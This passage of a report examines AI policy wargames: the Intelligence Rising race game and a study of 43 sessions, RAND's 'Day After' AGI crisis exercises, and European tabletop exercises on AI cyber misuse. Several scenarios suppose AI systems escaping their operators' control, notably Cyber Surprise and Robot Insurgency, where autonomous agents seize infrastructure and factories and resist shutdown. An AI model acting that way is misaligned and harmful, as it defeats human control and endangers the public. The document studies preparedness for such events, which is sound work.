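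Nobody would have faced consequences if the lessons of either exercise were not acted on. The actions from Alice were never assigned to anyone. Cygnus had a board, a work plan and two departments in charge. But by the time the board stopped meeting, the ministers overseeing it had stopped meeting too, and nobody outside government knew enough to complain.

Hallett recommends a national pandemic exercise at least every three years, running from the first outbreak through several waves, with outside experts to challenge the planning. She also wants governments to publish the findings of each exercise within three months, and a plan setting out who will do what within six. Under the three-month deadline, HHS would have had to publish its report on Crimson Contagion by November 2019.

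The UK Government (2025) reports that the prime minister set up a single ministerial committee for resilience in July 2024, and it has marked the inquiry's first recommendation, on simpler structures, as closed. But a committee of ministers was also responsible for pandemic planning after Cygnus, and it last met four months after the exercise. A better test of the new committee will be how many lessons from the next exercise are still open a year later, and whether a named official must explain each delay.

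## Intelligence Rising: a game about the race to advanced AI

Readers could check the British and American pandemic exercises against COVID-19. They can't yet check games about a race to advanced AI in the same way, because the race hasn't reached the point where most of these games end. For now, they can only judge the findings by how the designers built the game, who played it and what the organisers wrote down. The designers of Intelligence Rising, in which teams play governments and technology companies, have described all three in some detail, including the weak points.

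The game goes back to 2017, when Shahar Avin, a researcher at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), joined a three-person role play in Oxford about the future of AI. CSER's web page *Intelligence Rising* says the role play "did not end well". Over the next two years, Avin and others ran games in which players chose their own roles and could attempt anything, with a facilitator deciding the results. *Exploring AI Futures Through Role Play* (Avin, Gruetzemacher and Fox, 2019) describes more than 30 events with between 3 and 70 participants. One game ended in 2035 with unemployment at 17.1 percent, a universal basic income, a Chinese plan for a small city on Mars, and newspaper reports of an AGI, with sources' estimates of its safety ranging from 25 to 75 percent. The open format made games hard to compare, so the designers started adding rules in 2019.

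### Scores, actions and the technology tree

The standard game has four teams, usually of two or three people. Two teams play the governments of the United States and China. The other two play an American company (Alphabet or Microsoft) and a Chinese one (Tencent or Baidu). The game lasts four to six turns, each representing two years. A full session takes four to five hours, according to Axios' *Seeing the future of AI*.

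*A Strategic Exploration of AI Futures*, a set of slides that explains the rules to players, lists four scores for each team. Hard power is for military action, soft power is for persuasion and legislation, and cyber power is for hacking and defending against it. Budget can buy more of the other three. A team also has AI talent, which in this game covers data and computing power as well as researchers.

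Each turn, a team takes two policy actions, at least one of which must be public. Players can try whatever they think of, such as a blockade, a new tax or a bribe to a rival's engineer. A government that uses one action on unemployment and the other on a cyberattack cannot also pursue a treaty that turn. The team must also assign all its talent to research or to products, openly or in secret.

The technology tree shows which discoveries a team needs before it can attempt others. It has two lanes, one for AI that models language and the world, and one for AI that learns by trial and error in increasingly complex environments. On the first level of the language lane, a general language model earns a point of talent. It also unlocks a text-completion product, worth a point of budget, and automated propaganda, worth a point of soft power. The tree also contains safety technologies, but they compete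 for the same talent.

The fourth and highest level contains two systems that would end the race. One is AGI, which in this game means a single AI agent that pursues goals. The other is "comprehensive AI services" (CAIS), a broad collection of AI tools without a single agent in charge. The designers call both "radically transformative AI", meaning AI that changes society as deeply as farming or the steam engine did.

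New applications also cause "concerns", such as disinformation or mass unemployment. Governments can try to deal with these. Neglected concerns tend to lower global stability, a score that starts at 7 out of 10, and everyone loses if it falls to zero.

A team wins by leading the next-highest team by three points in one of the four scores for a full turn, or by safely developing AGI or CAIS. If anyone develops either without enough safety work, everyone loses.

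### One turn

The following turn is invented, but it uses the published rules. For simplicity, the facilitator rolls one six-sided die for each point a team spends, and a 5 or 6 counts as a success. One success is enough unless the facilitator decides otherwise.

By the fourth turn, global stability has fallen to 4 and Alphabet has the most AI talent. The teams walk around and negotiate, then commit to their moves without knowing what the others have chosen.

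| Team | First action (public) | Second action | AI talent |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Pass a law on reporting dangerous AI tests (3 soft power) | Public: offer visas to AI researchers (2 budget) | 1 on safety |
| Alphabet | Open a laboratory in Europe (2 budget) | Public: lobby against the reporting law (1 soft power) | 5 on a third-level language system |
| China | Propose an international safety institute (2 soft power) | Secret: copy Alphabet's research (4 cyber power) | 2 on safety |
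| Tencent | Recruit students through its video games (2 budget) | Secret: help China's hackers (1 cyber power) | 3 on a second-level language system |

The facilitator resolves all the moves together. Alphabet's five dice give it an 87 percent chance of at least one success, and it gets two. It now has the new system, which will also let it automate a lot of office work. The American law fails because its three dice show 2, 3 and 4. The facilitator explains that Alphabet's lobbyists have split Congress.

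China and Tencent have pooled five dice for the theft. The facilitator thinks Alphabet's network is fairly well defended and requires two successes, which gives them a 54 percent chance. They roll exactly two. The facilitator privately tells them that they have a copy of Alphabet's new system, and Alphabet's players don't find out.

The facilitator then narrates the next two years for everyone. Office workers lose their jobs, there are protests in several cities, and global stability drops to 3. The United States holds a presidential election every second turn, so the facilitator rolls dice to decide the winner, with the odds adjusted for the unrest. A new president wins, and the same players must now act as someone from the other party.

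The dice added chance to the turn, but the facilitator made most of the important decisions. Another facilitator might have let the law pass with one fewer die against it, required three successes from the hackers, or left stability at 4.

### Treaties and the last roll

Suppose the four teams agree on the fifth turn to stop all work towards AGI. The facilitator can then run an optional defection check, in which each party secretly says whether it will comply or try to cheat. How easy it is to cheat depends on how much effort the parties put into verifying the treaty.

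When a team is ready to deploy AGI or CAIS, the facilitator usually asks it to choose between deploying now and waiting. If the team deploys, a dice roll normally decides whether the system is safe. The roll represents what nobody can know in advance about the technology and the world's ability to govern it. The players usually have to roll even if everyone has kept a treaty to wait for verified safety.

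Several teams often reach this point on the final turn. Each then rolls separately, and a single unsafe system ruins the ending for all of them. If each team has a 70 percent chance of success, the chance that every system is safe is 49 percent with two teams and 34 percent with three.

### Forty-three games and 17 written records

In a 2025 study in the journal *Futures*, Ross Gruetzemacher of Wichita State University and colleagues reviewed 43 games played between September 2020 and July 2024, totaling almost 200 hours. Avin facilitated 20 of the games, the computer scientist James Fox 19, and Gruetzemacher 15, some of them jointly. All three had helped design the game and are among the study's four authors.

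After each game, the facilitator was supposed to fill in a form with the main events and a ranking of eleven themes, such as espionage, military threats and agreements between states. They did so for 17 games, or 40 percent of the total. About a quarter of the games also had a report to the client.

The fourth author, Alexander Saeri, had not facilitated any of the games. He gave each facilitator the forms from that person's own games, and each separately listed insights and recurring events. The three facilitators then met to sort their notes into clusters. This procedure made it harder for one of them to dominate the discussion, but they had been exchanging lessons for years, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among three strangers would be. The authors acknowledge this.

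Gruetzemacher and colleagues therefore report that something happened in "most games" or "quite a few games" without giving a count. They list the date, place and type of client for all 43 games, but not how each one ended. Pauly's study of Cold War games classified each game separately, which is why Ludvik could dispute particular cases. Dramatic endings are also easier to remember, so a facilitator may well recall a nuclear strike from 2021 better than a dull game in which the treaty held.

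### What happened in the games

Theft of research was among the most common events. Early on, teams used cyber power to spy on rivals or sabotage their work, and by the end a theft could change who was winning the race. Often one bloc led in AI while the other led in hacking, and teams that had spent the whole game on research discovered on the last turn that a rival had copied it. Players also commonly deceived each other, publicly condemning things they were doing in secret.

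The teams usually divided into an American and a Chinese bloc. China and its company often spent most of the game at the same table planning their moves together, although the facilitator had introduced them as separate teams. The American government had to offer its company money or favourable regulation to gain its cooperation, and the American company was much more likely than the Chinese company to act without its government's knowledge.

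In quite a few games, the side that was behind attacked to stop the leader from reaching transformative AI. It hacked the leader's laboratory, sent troops or, in a few games, used nuclear weapons. Players feared that whoever deployed transformative AI first would permanently impose their values on everyone else. In around a third of the more recent games, China also seized Taiwan's chip factories, which slowed the American companies but rarely decided the game.

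Governments tended to lag behind companies and respond to the previous problem. For example, some government players were still debating misinformation when a company was close to transformative AI. By the fourth turn, global stability had typically fallen from 7 to 2 or 3.

Few games produced an agreement to slow down or to develop transformative AI jointly, and in those that did, at least one party with a lot of AI talent usually defected. In most games, someone championed AI safety, and companies spent a lot of time explaining its importance to governments. But the same companies often neglected safety until the last moment or tried to get others to pay for it. No team delayed deploying transformative AI because of imminent safety concerns, although the facilitators offered that choice in almost all games.

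### Assumptions that came back as findings

Gruetzemacher and colleagues say they designed the game so that companies race ahead and create problems for states unless governments act early. They report that companies outpaced governments in most games. This result shows that the rules work as intended, but a reader who sees only the summary might take it as evidence about real governments.

The finding has some value, because governments could have acted early and usually didn't. But the government players had at most 12 policy actions to cover 12 years, and about half an hour for each turn. Some of those actions also failed on a dice roll. Real governments are slow too, but they have thousands of officials who can work on misinformation and AGI at the same time.

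The table sorts the main patterns in the same way. The designers do not provide such a breakdown, so this one is an interpretation of the published rules.

| Pattern | Supplied by the rules or the facilitator | Decided by the players |
|---|---|---|
| Companies outpace governments | Companies advance by default; governments get two actions a turn | Whether to regulate early |
| American elections upset agreements | A vote every second turn, with dice; no equivalent for China | What the new president does |
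| China nationalises its company more easily | Extra dice rolls for the American government | Whether to try |
| Teams steal research | A cyber score, secret moves and hacking tools | How often, and from whom |
| Teams form national blocs | Companies and governments from the same two countries | How closely to cooperate |
| The side that is behind attacks | Victory for dominance or for safe AGI or CAIS | Whether to attack |
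| Parties to treaties defect | A secret question to each party | The answer |
| Nobody delays deployment | Victory for deploying safely; few turns left | The answer to an explicit offer |

The differences between the two countries are largely built into the game. When the American government tried to nationalise a company, the facilitator might require an additional roll for opposition in Congress or for a legal challenge. Chinese players faced no such obstacle. This may be realistic, but the games can't confirm it. Nor can they confirm the effect of elections. Gruetzemacher told Axios that the race tends to change a great deal when power changes hands in Washington, but that is to be expected in a game where dice can replace the American president every four years and nothing comparable happens to China's leader.

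The facilitators supplied some of the game's assumptions during play, beyond those in the rules. Gruetzemacher and colleagues observe that military conflict never improved the endgame, since it destroyed data centres, killed researchers and gave everyone a reason to hurry. But when a player orders an air strike, the facilitator decides what it destroys and how other countries react. A facilitator who believed that a limited strike could force both sides to negotiate might have seen some endgames improve. The three facilitators are similar in age, gender and academic background, so they may well share beliefs about the effects of conflict.

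The designers also deliberately made technical progress faster than their own median estimates, so that players would take rapid change seriously and world politics would still look familiar when transformative AI arrived. They warned players about this in the debriefs of the early games. Actual progress through 2024 was closer to progress in the game than they had expected. This is evidence from outside the game that supports the technology tree, but it doesn't show that governments or companies would respond to such progress as the players did.

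### Blocs, attacks and broken treaties

Players had more influence on the formation of blocs, because nobody told the Chinese teams to sit together. Still, such alliances are an obvious choice in a game with two rival countries and a company from each. In the earlier version, Avin and colleagues saw a wider variety of stable coalitions, including some between governments and some between the heads of rival laboratories. That version had the same countries but assigned two named people to each organisation, such as a chief executive and a head of research, which may have made it easier to find allies on the other side.

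The decision to attack was also the players' own, but the rules made it attractive. A team that is about to lose the race on the last turn risks little by attacking, because the session ends before anyone has to live with the consequences, whereas a real president would have to govern the country afterward. RAND has also examined attacks between AI rivals in its own games, under different rules.

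Defection is harder to judge. When a facilitator takes each team aside and asks whether it intends to cheat, even players who had not considered cheating will start to consider it. When the result is "at least one defection", most parties may still have kept their word. If each of four parties had a 20 percent chance of cheating, independently of the others, at least one would cheat in 59 percent of games. This is still alarming for a treaty on AGI, because one party cheating may be enough to cause a disaster. But it doesn't imply that most players are treacherous, and only a small number of games had such a treaty.

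The earlier version is a partial comparison, because the designers had not yet formalised the victory conditions. Players in almost all of those early games still put everything they could into pursuing more advanced AI, even when it was unclear what they would gain and earlier advances had caused harm. The victory conditions therefore can't be the whole explanation for racing, though any game that rewards research with new cards and powers will encourage people to do more of it. Avin and colleagues also found that agreements in the early games were easier to reach when cooperation started early or when players recognised a common threat, such as an unsafe system nearing completion, which might suggest that the later rules made cooperation harder.

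### Why nobody waited

The study's most striking finding is that no team delayed deployment. Many players knew about AI safety and had argued for it during the game, the facilitator reminded them that they could wait, and a bad roll would lose the game for everybody. If people like this don't wait, a chief executive with impatient investors seems unlikely to.

But under these rules, deploying can be the better move for a team that wants to win. Suppose a company's system has a 60 percent chance of being safe. Another turn of safety work would raise this to 80 percent, but a rival has a 40 percent chance of deploying first, with a system that is also 60 percent likely to be safe.

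| Choice | Chance that the company wins | Chance that the world is safe |
|---|---|---|
| Deploy now | 60% | 60% |
| Wait one turn | 48% | 72% |

With these invented numbers, a player who wants to win deploys, while one who cares most about the world waits. Other numbers would give a different answer. The designers built this conflict into the game because it could also arise in reality. But how tempting it is to deploy depends on how much worse a rival's victory is than one's own. Under the rules, a team gets nothing if its rival deploys a safe system, whereas in reality the people at the losing company would survive and might be rather well off. All teams can lose together, so one team's loss isn't always another's gain. Gruetzemacher and colleagues nevertheless call the game "implicitly" zero-sum, and players may well treat it that way.

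On the final turn, players may have no reason to wait. They have played for four hours and want to know how the story ends, but if the company waits, the facilitator might have to stop the game without an ending. A real laboratory that waits six months still exists afterwards. To find out how much this difference affects players' choices, the facilitator could hide the number of turns or promise a second session in which the company would benefit from the delay.

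The result also depends on how delay is defined. The same study reports that players sometimes paused development before they reached AGI or CAIS, to give themselves time to check that it was safe, and that this often prevented a catastrophe. It describes such pauses as perhaps less realistic. No team, however, held back a system it was ready to deploy. A team that announces two years of testing before it deploys AGI could count as pausing development or as holding back a ready system. Written forms exist for only 17 games, so doubtful cases have to be settled from three people's memories. The broader question of how far any game's results carry over includes how firmly zero cases in 43 games rule out delay, and how that record compares with what real laboratories have done.

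### Who played

The players knew more about AI than the general public. In at least 10 of the 43 games, more than half the players worked in AI development or governance, and in another 15, more than half were training to do so. At most four games had no players with such a background. Their knowledge helped players come up with plausible moves, but many also arrived with similar expectations about how an AI race might end.

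Five of the 43 games (12 percent) took place at conferences of the effective altruism movement, whose members try to find the most effective ways to do good and often worry about AI. These games had 20 to 60 participants each, while the other 38 usually had 8 to 12. If all 38 were of that size, between about a fifth and a half of all players took part at the conferences. Groups elsewhere mostly heard about the game by word of mouth, which tends to spread among people with the same interests.

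It isn't obvious how this affects the results. People who worry about AI should be more likely than others to regulate early and delay deployment, so it is more notable that they didn't. But they have also read many stories in which a race ends in disaster, and they may have acted one out. Only games with other kinds of players could separate the two effects.

Many of the games were for students, with seven run for university courses and six for student groups. The list of clients has no category for governments, though three games are listed under "other". In the Cold War games that Pauly studied, undergraduates were much less cautious than officials, so the attacks in Intelligence Rising may be weak evidence of how a cabinet would act.

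The findings about China need the most caution. None of the in-person games took place there, and most players came from the United States and Europe. These players portrayed the Chinese government as careful about AI safety and more predictable than the American one, so when China won, someone had often done the safety work. Gruetzemacher and colleagues write that, partly as a result, they have become more willing to accept a Chinese victory, provided that Western countries keep their autonomy.

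One can defend this view on other grounds, since losing a race is better than a global catastrophe, but the games support it only weakly. They show how Western players imagine Chinese leaders, and the study found that players were less comfortable in Chinese roles. It also found that even Americans had trouble switching from playing a president of one party to playing one from the other. It describes changes from a Democratic to a Republican president as very disruptive, though much depended on how the players chose to portray the new president.

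### The designers' own doubts and what came next

The designers acknowledge most of these objections. They concede that facilitators steer the story, both deliberately and unintentionally, and recruit new colleagues through their own networks. They note that players tended to be young, educated and affluent. They also see the game's focus on large companies as a weakness, since small start-ups were developing some of the most innovative AI. They would like other teams to build and run their own games so that people can compare the results.

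CSER lists the game's first function as making transformative AI and its risks feel more plausible, especially to policy teams in governments and companies. The study also describes it as primarily a teaching game. Having a race, a crisis and a hard choice at the end of every session is useful for teaching, but it limits the game's value for research because the designers have selected the dramatic cases in advance.

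People outside the study tend to miss such distinctions. Axios reported that the project "validates growing alarm" about reckless competition. A game can't validate an alarm that its designers felt before they wrote the rules, but it can make the alarm more specific. For example, it can show players that good safety research is of little use if a rival can steal the system it was meant for.

In 2023 the designers added a "policy tree", based on newer research on how to govern advanced AI. The study excludes all games that used it, and no results from those games appear to have been published. Such results would be interesting because players on government teams had struggled to think of good policies. If government teams act much earlier when given a list of options, part of their slowness came from having to invent policies in half an hour. However, the list would introduce a new bias, since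 players can more easily choose a policy that someone has already written down.

A better test would change only the victory conditions. Some groups could play under the present rules, while others could win jointly if anyone deployed a safe system under an agreed treaty. If the groups had similar players and the test used several facilitators who didn't know what result to expect, a large difference in attacks or defections between the two sets of rules would show how much of the race came from the rules. This would be an alternative-conditions game in Bartels's sense, and it would require many more runs than a teaching programme normally needs.

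The designers also survey participants before and after play. CSER promises on its page to publish academic papers based on these surveys, observation and the facilitators' assessments, and the 2025 study mentions separate work with surveys and interviews. No evaluation appears to have been published yet. The facilitators have the impression that the game can greatly change what players believe about AI. If the surveys confirm this, the accuracy of the game's built-in assumptions becomes more important, because players will come away believing some of them. Gruetzemacher told Axios that he would like to bring the game to Washington, especially to members of the Trump administration.

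A 2026 documentary has the same title. SXSW London's *Intelligence Rising* (2026) describes the film as the story of a war game designed by the AI expert Marc Warner, so it is not a record of these 43 games.

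## RAND's exercises on governments facing an AI crisis

RAND's exercises on AGI each cover a single crisis, and all the players belong to the same government, whereas Intelligence Rising has competing teams and covers eight to twelve years in an afternoon. RAND wants to find out what senior officials would need to know when an AI crisis reaches them, and what they would wish somebody had prepared.

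The series is called Infinite Potential. Rich Girven, a RAND researcher on the project, counted 52 two-hour runs of nine scenarios in about a year, totaling more than 1,400 player-hours, or 13 to 14 players per run. RAND now reports "hundreds" of simulations on its web page *"Day After" AGI Games*. Girven says the aim is preparedness, not prediction.

Smith and colleagues consider the effects of AGI too large and too uncertain for the US government to deal with mainly by making policy in advance. They assume policy will develop through crises instead, so every session starts after prevention has failed. At the end of some runs, the players discuss what could have prevented the crisis, but they never play out a world in which a government acted early.

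### One meeting in two turns

RAND calls the format "Day After", a method its researchers described in a 2003 book on defence decisions. The players act as the Principals Committee, which advises the US president. An expert briefs them on the crisis and they can ask questions. They then discuss options that, in the game's scenario, the committee's staff have prepared, and recommend a course of action.

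In the second turn, the expert returns with news that usually makes things worse. The players discuss their options again, and the facilitator asks what they now think of their first recommendations. The role-play is light, so someone playing the treasury secretary represents the treasury's interests but doesn't have to imitate the real secretary. The crisis is set 12 to 18 months in the future, in a world that otherwise resembles the present.

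A notetaker listens for key issues, which are judgements the players' decisions depend on, such as who launched an attack. The notetaker also listens for capabilities the players wish the government had and for missing playbooks, RAND's term for plans.

The notetakers also record capabilities and playbooks that the discussion only implies. For example, some players asked whether the government could shut down the riskiest machines without shutting down all of them. Smith and colleagues inferred that the government would need to know which machines are in use, work with the companies that own them, and perhaps have off switches built in. These inferences are sensible, but readers can't always tell whether a player asked for something or an analyst inferred it later. The prepared options cause a similar problem, because players who pick one are choosing an idea that RAND came up with.

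### How long would a lead last?

In the Two Moonshots scenario, American intelligence agencies report that the Chinese Communist Party has decided to spend $200 billion on a programme to reach AGI within 12 months. In the second turn, a leading American AI company announces that its system has crossed a performance threshold, which it claims represents AGI, and asks the government for direct support. Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025) report on six runs of the scenario in *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario*.

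The players had to judge whether China's timetable was realistic and whether a company that wanted help was right about its own product. They also debated what was holding American companies back. Many favoured more investment and looser energy regulation, and saw opportunities to give the laboratories access to sensitive or even classified data.

Some players believed in a first-mover advantage, meaning that the first country to reach AGI would gain a lead its rivals could not easily make up. According to Predd and colleagues, these players argued for more aggressive responses, which the government could carry out only by bypassing its usual procedures. Players' views on this advantage also affected how seriously they took options that might help American AI but make the relationship with China less stable.

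A made-up example shows why this belief matters. Suppose the United States would lose 10 points for every year that China led in AGI. Sabotaging the Chinese programme would work, but it carries an expected loss of 50 points because it might start a war. Sabotage would save 10 points if American companies would otherwise catch up in a year, and 100 points if they would need ten years. Two players who agree about the danger of war can therefore still give the president opposite advice.

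Players can also disagree because they define AGI differently. Some definitions require only that a machine match people at every intellectual task, while others emphasise how quickly it could surpass them. A player using the second kind of definition will probably think there is much less time to act.

Other players worried more about AI than about China and were willing to give up some of the American advantage for an understanding with Beijing that would make people safer in the long run. Players who worried more about falling behind than about the danger to humanity wanted to slow China down or speed up American AI development.

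These results don't prove that belief in a lasting lead caused the aggressive advice. People who already favour a hard line against China may find such a lead easier to believe in. RAND could test whether the belief matters by telling half of the groups that American companies would catch up within six months, and the other half that they never would. If the second half chose sabotage much more often, the belief would be the likely cause.

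### Access that is about to disappear

The players in Cyber Surprise have a strong reason to hurry. *Wargaming an AGI cyber surprise*, a newsletter article about RAND's report on the scenario, describes six sessions in 2025 with RAND analysts, outside experts and, in some cases, former senior national security officials.

At the start, American intelligence learns that China has built LING MAO, an AI system that automates software engineering, including the repair of security flaws. As it comes online, it patches Chinese computers at unprecedented speed, and the United States starts to lose its years-old access to Chinese networks. Over the following week, cyberattacks hit American manufacturers, banks and telephone networks. Other attacks cripple systems in Taiwan just before a typhoon that threatens its chip factories. The evidence points to Beijing but is not conclusive. An AI system may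 have escaped its operators' control, or a third party may be taking advantage of the confusion.

Many players argued for aggressive countermeasures, such as sabotaging LING MAO or using the remaining access before it disappeared. Some raised the possibility of stealing the model. Several described the situation as "use it or lose it". They feared a lasting change in the balance of power, which they thought justified the risk of retaliation.

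The same reasoning applies even before the cyberattacks start, when China is repairing its own computers. The repairs are almost purely defensive, but each one removes something the Americans had planned to rely on. Scholars of international relations call this a security dilemma, in which one state makes its rival less safe by making itself safer. The exercise shows how AI could create such a dilemma without anyone building a new weapon.

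But the designers had given the players an asset that was losing its value by the hour. If the patches had taken two years, "use it or lose it" would have been a much weaker argument. The players also escalated without facing a Chinese team that could treat the sabotage order as an act of war and respond. In Proud Prophet, by contrast, American players found out that the other side would fire back.

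The exercise is harder to interpret because its second turn is fixed. The cyberattacks come a week later whatever players recommend in the first turn. Players who recommend sabotage will see the attacks as China's revenge, while players who recommend restraint may conclude that restraint failed. A group can learn how it feels to be surprised twice, but not which policy is better.

The players also felt that they lacked basic information. They had no reliable intelligence about what LING MAO could do. And they did not know how far comparable American models had progressed, so they could not tell whether the United States was behind.

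If players escalate because they fear a permanent disadvantage, a government could try to make the disadvantage less permanent. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) argue that a race driven by expectations of an overwhelming first-mover advantage is a serious risk to the United States. They propose making the systems around AI more resilient, to deter conflict without disrupting American progress. The idea draws on the Cold War, when nuclear forces that could survive an attack gave each side less reason to strike first. A version of Cyber Surprise in which the United States already had resilient networks could test whether players escalated less.

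### One attack, three suspects

Robot Insurgency begins with a cyberattack that kills 26 people in Los Angeles. The attackers have taken over self-driving vehicles, drones, robots, and parts of the water and power supply. Other countries report similar attacks. In the first turn nobody knows who is responsible. In all four runs the players tried to work it out, and they wanted a different response for each suspect.

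| Suspect | What the players wanted | China's role |
|---|---|---|
| China | Treat the attack as an act of war and forestall Chinese moves elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait | Enemy |
| Terrorists | Build a broad international coalition | Welcome member |
| A rogue AI agent | Lock down networks quickly so that the agent can't spread | Necessary partner |

The United States could hardly mobilise against China around Taiwan while asking it for close cooperation on network security. Suppose the intelligence agencies see a 50 percent chance that China was responsible, a 30 percent chance that it was a rogue agent and a 20 percent chance that it was terrorists. A president who acts against China then has a one in two chance of threatening a country that was not responsible and whose help he needs. With these odds, waiting for better information may be very valuable, unless another attack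 comes first. The players said that uncertainty about further attacks would push them towards more aggressive action.

They also looked for steps that would make sense whoever was behind the attack, which they called no-regret options. These included protecting critical infrastructure and military communications, isolating data centres that the attackers might have compromised, and planning how to disable dangerous robots and vehicles. The list is one of the more useful results of the exercise, because a government can prepare these steps without knowing who will attack it.

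In the second turn, the players learn that the attackers are autonomous AI agents. The agents have spread around the world and begun to take control of factories, and they don't communicate. Players in all four runs wanted to fight back but didn't know how. Their ideas ranged from cutting off a single infected data centre to setting off electromagnetic pulse weapons, which destroy electronics over a wide area. In one run, players pointed out that the agents had probably compromised the telephone and data networks too, so the government might have no safe way to coordinate a response.

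Two of the groups discussed what ordinary people should do. Some players thought citizens could help by destroying machines that might be dangerous. Others objected that crowds might smash systems the government needed to end the crisis. Neither group reached agreement, though both thought the government needed a plan for talking to the public.

All the groups wanted to cooperate with China in the second turn, and players suggested setting up a back channel in advance. They also asked for ways to deter China and other states from exploiting the crisis. These aims are compatible, since Washington and Moscow had a hotline while they were aiming missiles at each other. But if officials spend the first week preparing for war with China, China may not respond through the back channel in the second.

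Every group asked who the attacker was, which is unsurprising because the designers had hidden it. The finding that the responses were mutually exclusive is more informative, because the players had to work that out from their own preferences. Even this result might change if somebody played China. The attack had also hit other countries, and a Chinese team could have denied responsibility and offered its own data on the attack. The Americans would then have had to decide whether to trust that data, instead of guessing without hearing from China.

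Attribution was just as difficult when the attack was less obvious. RAND's *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Societal Warfare Games* covers seven games held between June 2025 and April 2026. In them, China spreads propaganda that exploits Americans' anger about losing jobs to AI and their fears about AI safety, and later physically attacks AI infrastructure. Players struggled to tell protest from foreign influence and to choose a response in time for it to help. State and local officials might face such a campaign first, without a clear way to communicate with federal agencies.

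RAND reports that players concluded the propaganda worked because its targets already distrusted the government and AI companies, not because it was convincing. The games could not test this explanation, because they had no public whose beliefs anyone could measure. The propaganda's success was written into the scenario, and the players offered a reason for it. Their explanation may well be correct, but researchers would have to study real audiences to find out.

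### An open-weight rival

*Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes three exercises with senior officials in Germany, the Netherlands and France. The trouble in these exercises starts with a company that the government itself supports, whereas the American scenarios mostly involve a foreign power or a machine out of control. RAND Europe developed the exercises with the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies AI risks, and Mila, an AI research institute in Quebec. The team based them on the 2026 *International AI Safety Report*.

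In each country, 15 to 20 officials played members of a cabinet. In the scenario, criminals were using FlowGPT, a fictional AI model, for large-scale cyberattacks. The government had publicly backed and funded the model's developer, so ministers who acted against the company would be admitting their own failure and damaging a national asset.

They also had no trustworthy way to find out how dangerous the model was, because the company assessed the risks itself and nothing obliged it to do so or to be impartial. The American company in Two Moonshots put its government in a similar position, although the likely bias was the reverse. A company that wants support has a reason to exaggerate what its model can do, while one that fears restrictions has a reason to understate it. Independent testers would help in both cases.

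In the second turn, a competitor releases an equally capable model with few safeguards. The model is open-weight, so anyone can download it and run it on their own computers. Until then, ministers could press FlowGPT's developer to block criminals' accounts or restrict what the model does, and they could threaten to withdraw public money. None of this works on a model that criminals have already copied. They don't need accounts to use it, and they can remove the safeguards themselves.

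This affects how well the officials' recommendations would work. They wanted to use public funding and government contracts to make developers share more information. That could work with the company behind FlowGPT, which depends on the state, but it would achieve little against a foreign developer that has never asked for money. Protecting hospitals and power stations from attack, which the officials also discussed, would help against both models. A government that plans only for the game's first turn may therefore spend its effort on powers that can become useless once someone downloads the foreign model.

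The officials also lost time debating what they were facing instead of responding to it, because they hadn't agreed on when a series of cyberattacks becomes a national crisis. The observers saw this delay happen, so it is stronger evidence than a wish expressed in a debrief. The officials concluded that governments should set thresholds beforehand. They also wanted an advance review of which national systems were most exposed, because without one they couldn't decide what to protect first.

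The players had to choose between sharing intelligence with a small group of trusted allies and sharing it widely, possibly even with adversaries. Wider sharing would help more countries defend themselves, but it could also reveal to an enemy which weaknesses the government had found. Shamir and colleagues add that international negotiations were too slow to help during the crisis, so the players wanted frameworks that countries could activate quickly.

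### Four gaps that recur

The exercises have different villains and players, but four weaknesses recur. The last column of the following table is an interpretation of the scenarios.

| Gap | Where players met it | What the designers had supplied |
|---|---|---|
| Finding out who is responsible | Robot Insurgency, Cyber Surprise, Societal Warfare | An attacker whom the evidence doesn't clearly identify |
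| Knowing what AI systems can do | Two Moonshots, Cyber Surprise, Robot Insurgency, Europe | Claims or systems that the government can't check |
| Being able to shut systems down | Robot Insurgency, Europe | Machines in private hands; a model anyone can copy |
| Coordinating with allies | Robot Insurgency, Cyber Surprise, Societal Warfare, Europe | A threat that crosses borders |

The designers therefore made sure that most of these problems would arise. The players looked for remedies, and either found none or disagreed about the ones they found. For instance, the Robot Insurgency players wanted to shut down only the machines at risk, but doubted that the government could do it, because companies own most of these machines and many come from abroad. Some players added that an off switch would have to be a physical part of the machine, because an attacker who controls the software could make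 the machine ignore a command to stop.

Players in two of the runs also raised concerns about security and civil rights. A switch that lets the government stop every delivery robot in a city could help in a crisis, but a hacker or an authoritarian president could also use it. Anyone proposing such switches would need to decide who may use them, and people are unlikely to settle that in a two-hour meeting about an emergency.

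Some of this can be checked without another exercise. A lawyer can check whether a government can legally order a data centre offline, and an auditor can count the officials able to test an AI model. The gap in attribution is harder to assess from documents, because investigators' success depends on what the attacker does. Players may also underestimate what intelligence agencies already have, since few players would know about every secret programme.

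In other scenarios, the players' requests have less to do with AI. Shenk, Chessen and colleagues (2026), in *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario*, report on ten exercises with 119 participants. In the scenario, an AI-generated virus escapes by accident and causes a pandemic, while several governments and other groups race to acquire similar weapons. The players debated whether AI changes biological threats fundamentally or only makes them somewhat worse, and whether to restrict AI models or concentrate on the people who might misuse them. They ranked better biological surveillance and early warning above all other capabilities.

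Someone planning for an ordinary pandemic would also have asked for a surveillance system for viruses. This makes the request more credible, just as the findings of the British pandemic exercises were more credible because they recurred. The system would be useful even if the designers are wrong about AI.

RAND also synthesized 26 games played from June 2025 to February 2026. The games cover five scenarios: Cyber Surprise, Remote Control, Business and Civil Society, and two about energy, one in Europe and one on the Korean peninsula. RAND looked for what players thought a government would need once AGI had outpaced governance, in a period when legitimacy, economic stability and technical control might all collapse.

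### Whose wishes the reports record

Smith and colleagues give a breakdown of the players in Robot Insurgency, grouped here into three categories.

| Run | Current or former top officials | Current or former government staff | Analysts from RAND and elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 12 |
| 2 | 3 | 0 | 10 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 11 |
| 4 | 3 | 8 | 0 |
| Total | 7 | 10 | 33 |

Two-thirds of the 50 players were analysts, and in the third run nine of the twelve were junior analysts. The players were chosen for their knowledge of AI and security policy, so they weren't comparable to the undergraduates in the Cold War games. But few of them had ever recommended a military strike to a president. The fourth run was closer to a real meeting because all eleven players had worked in government.

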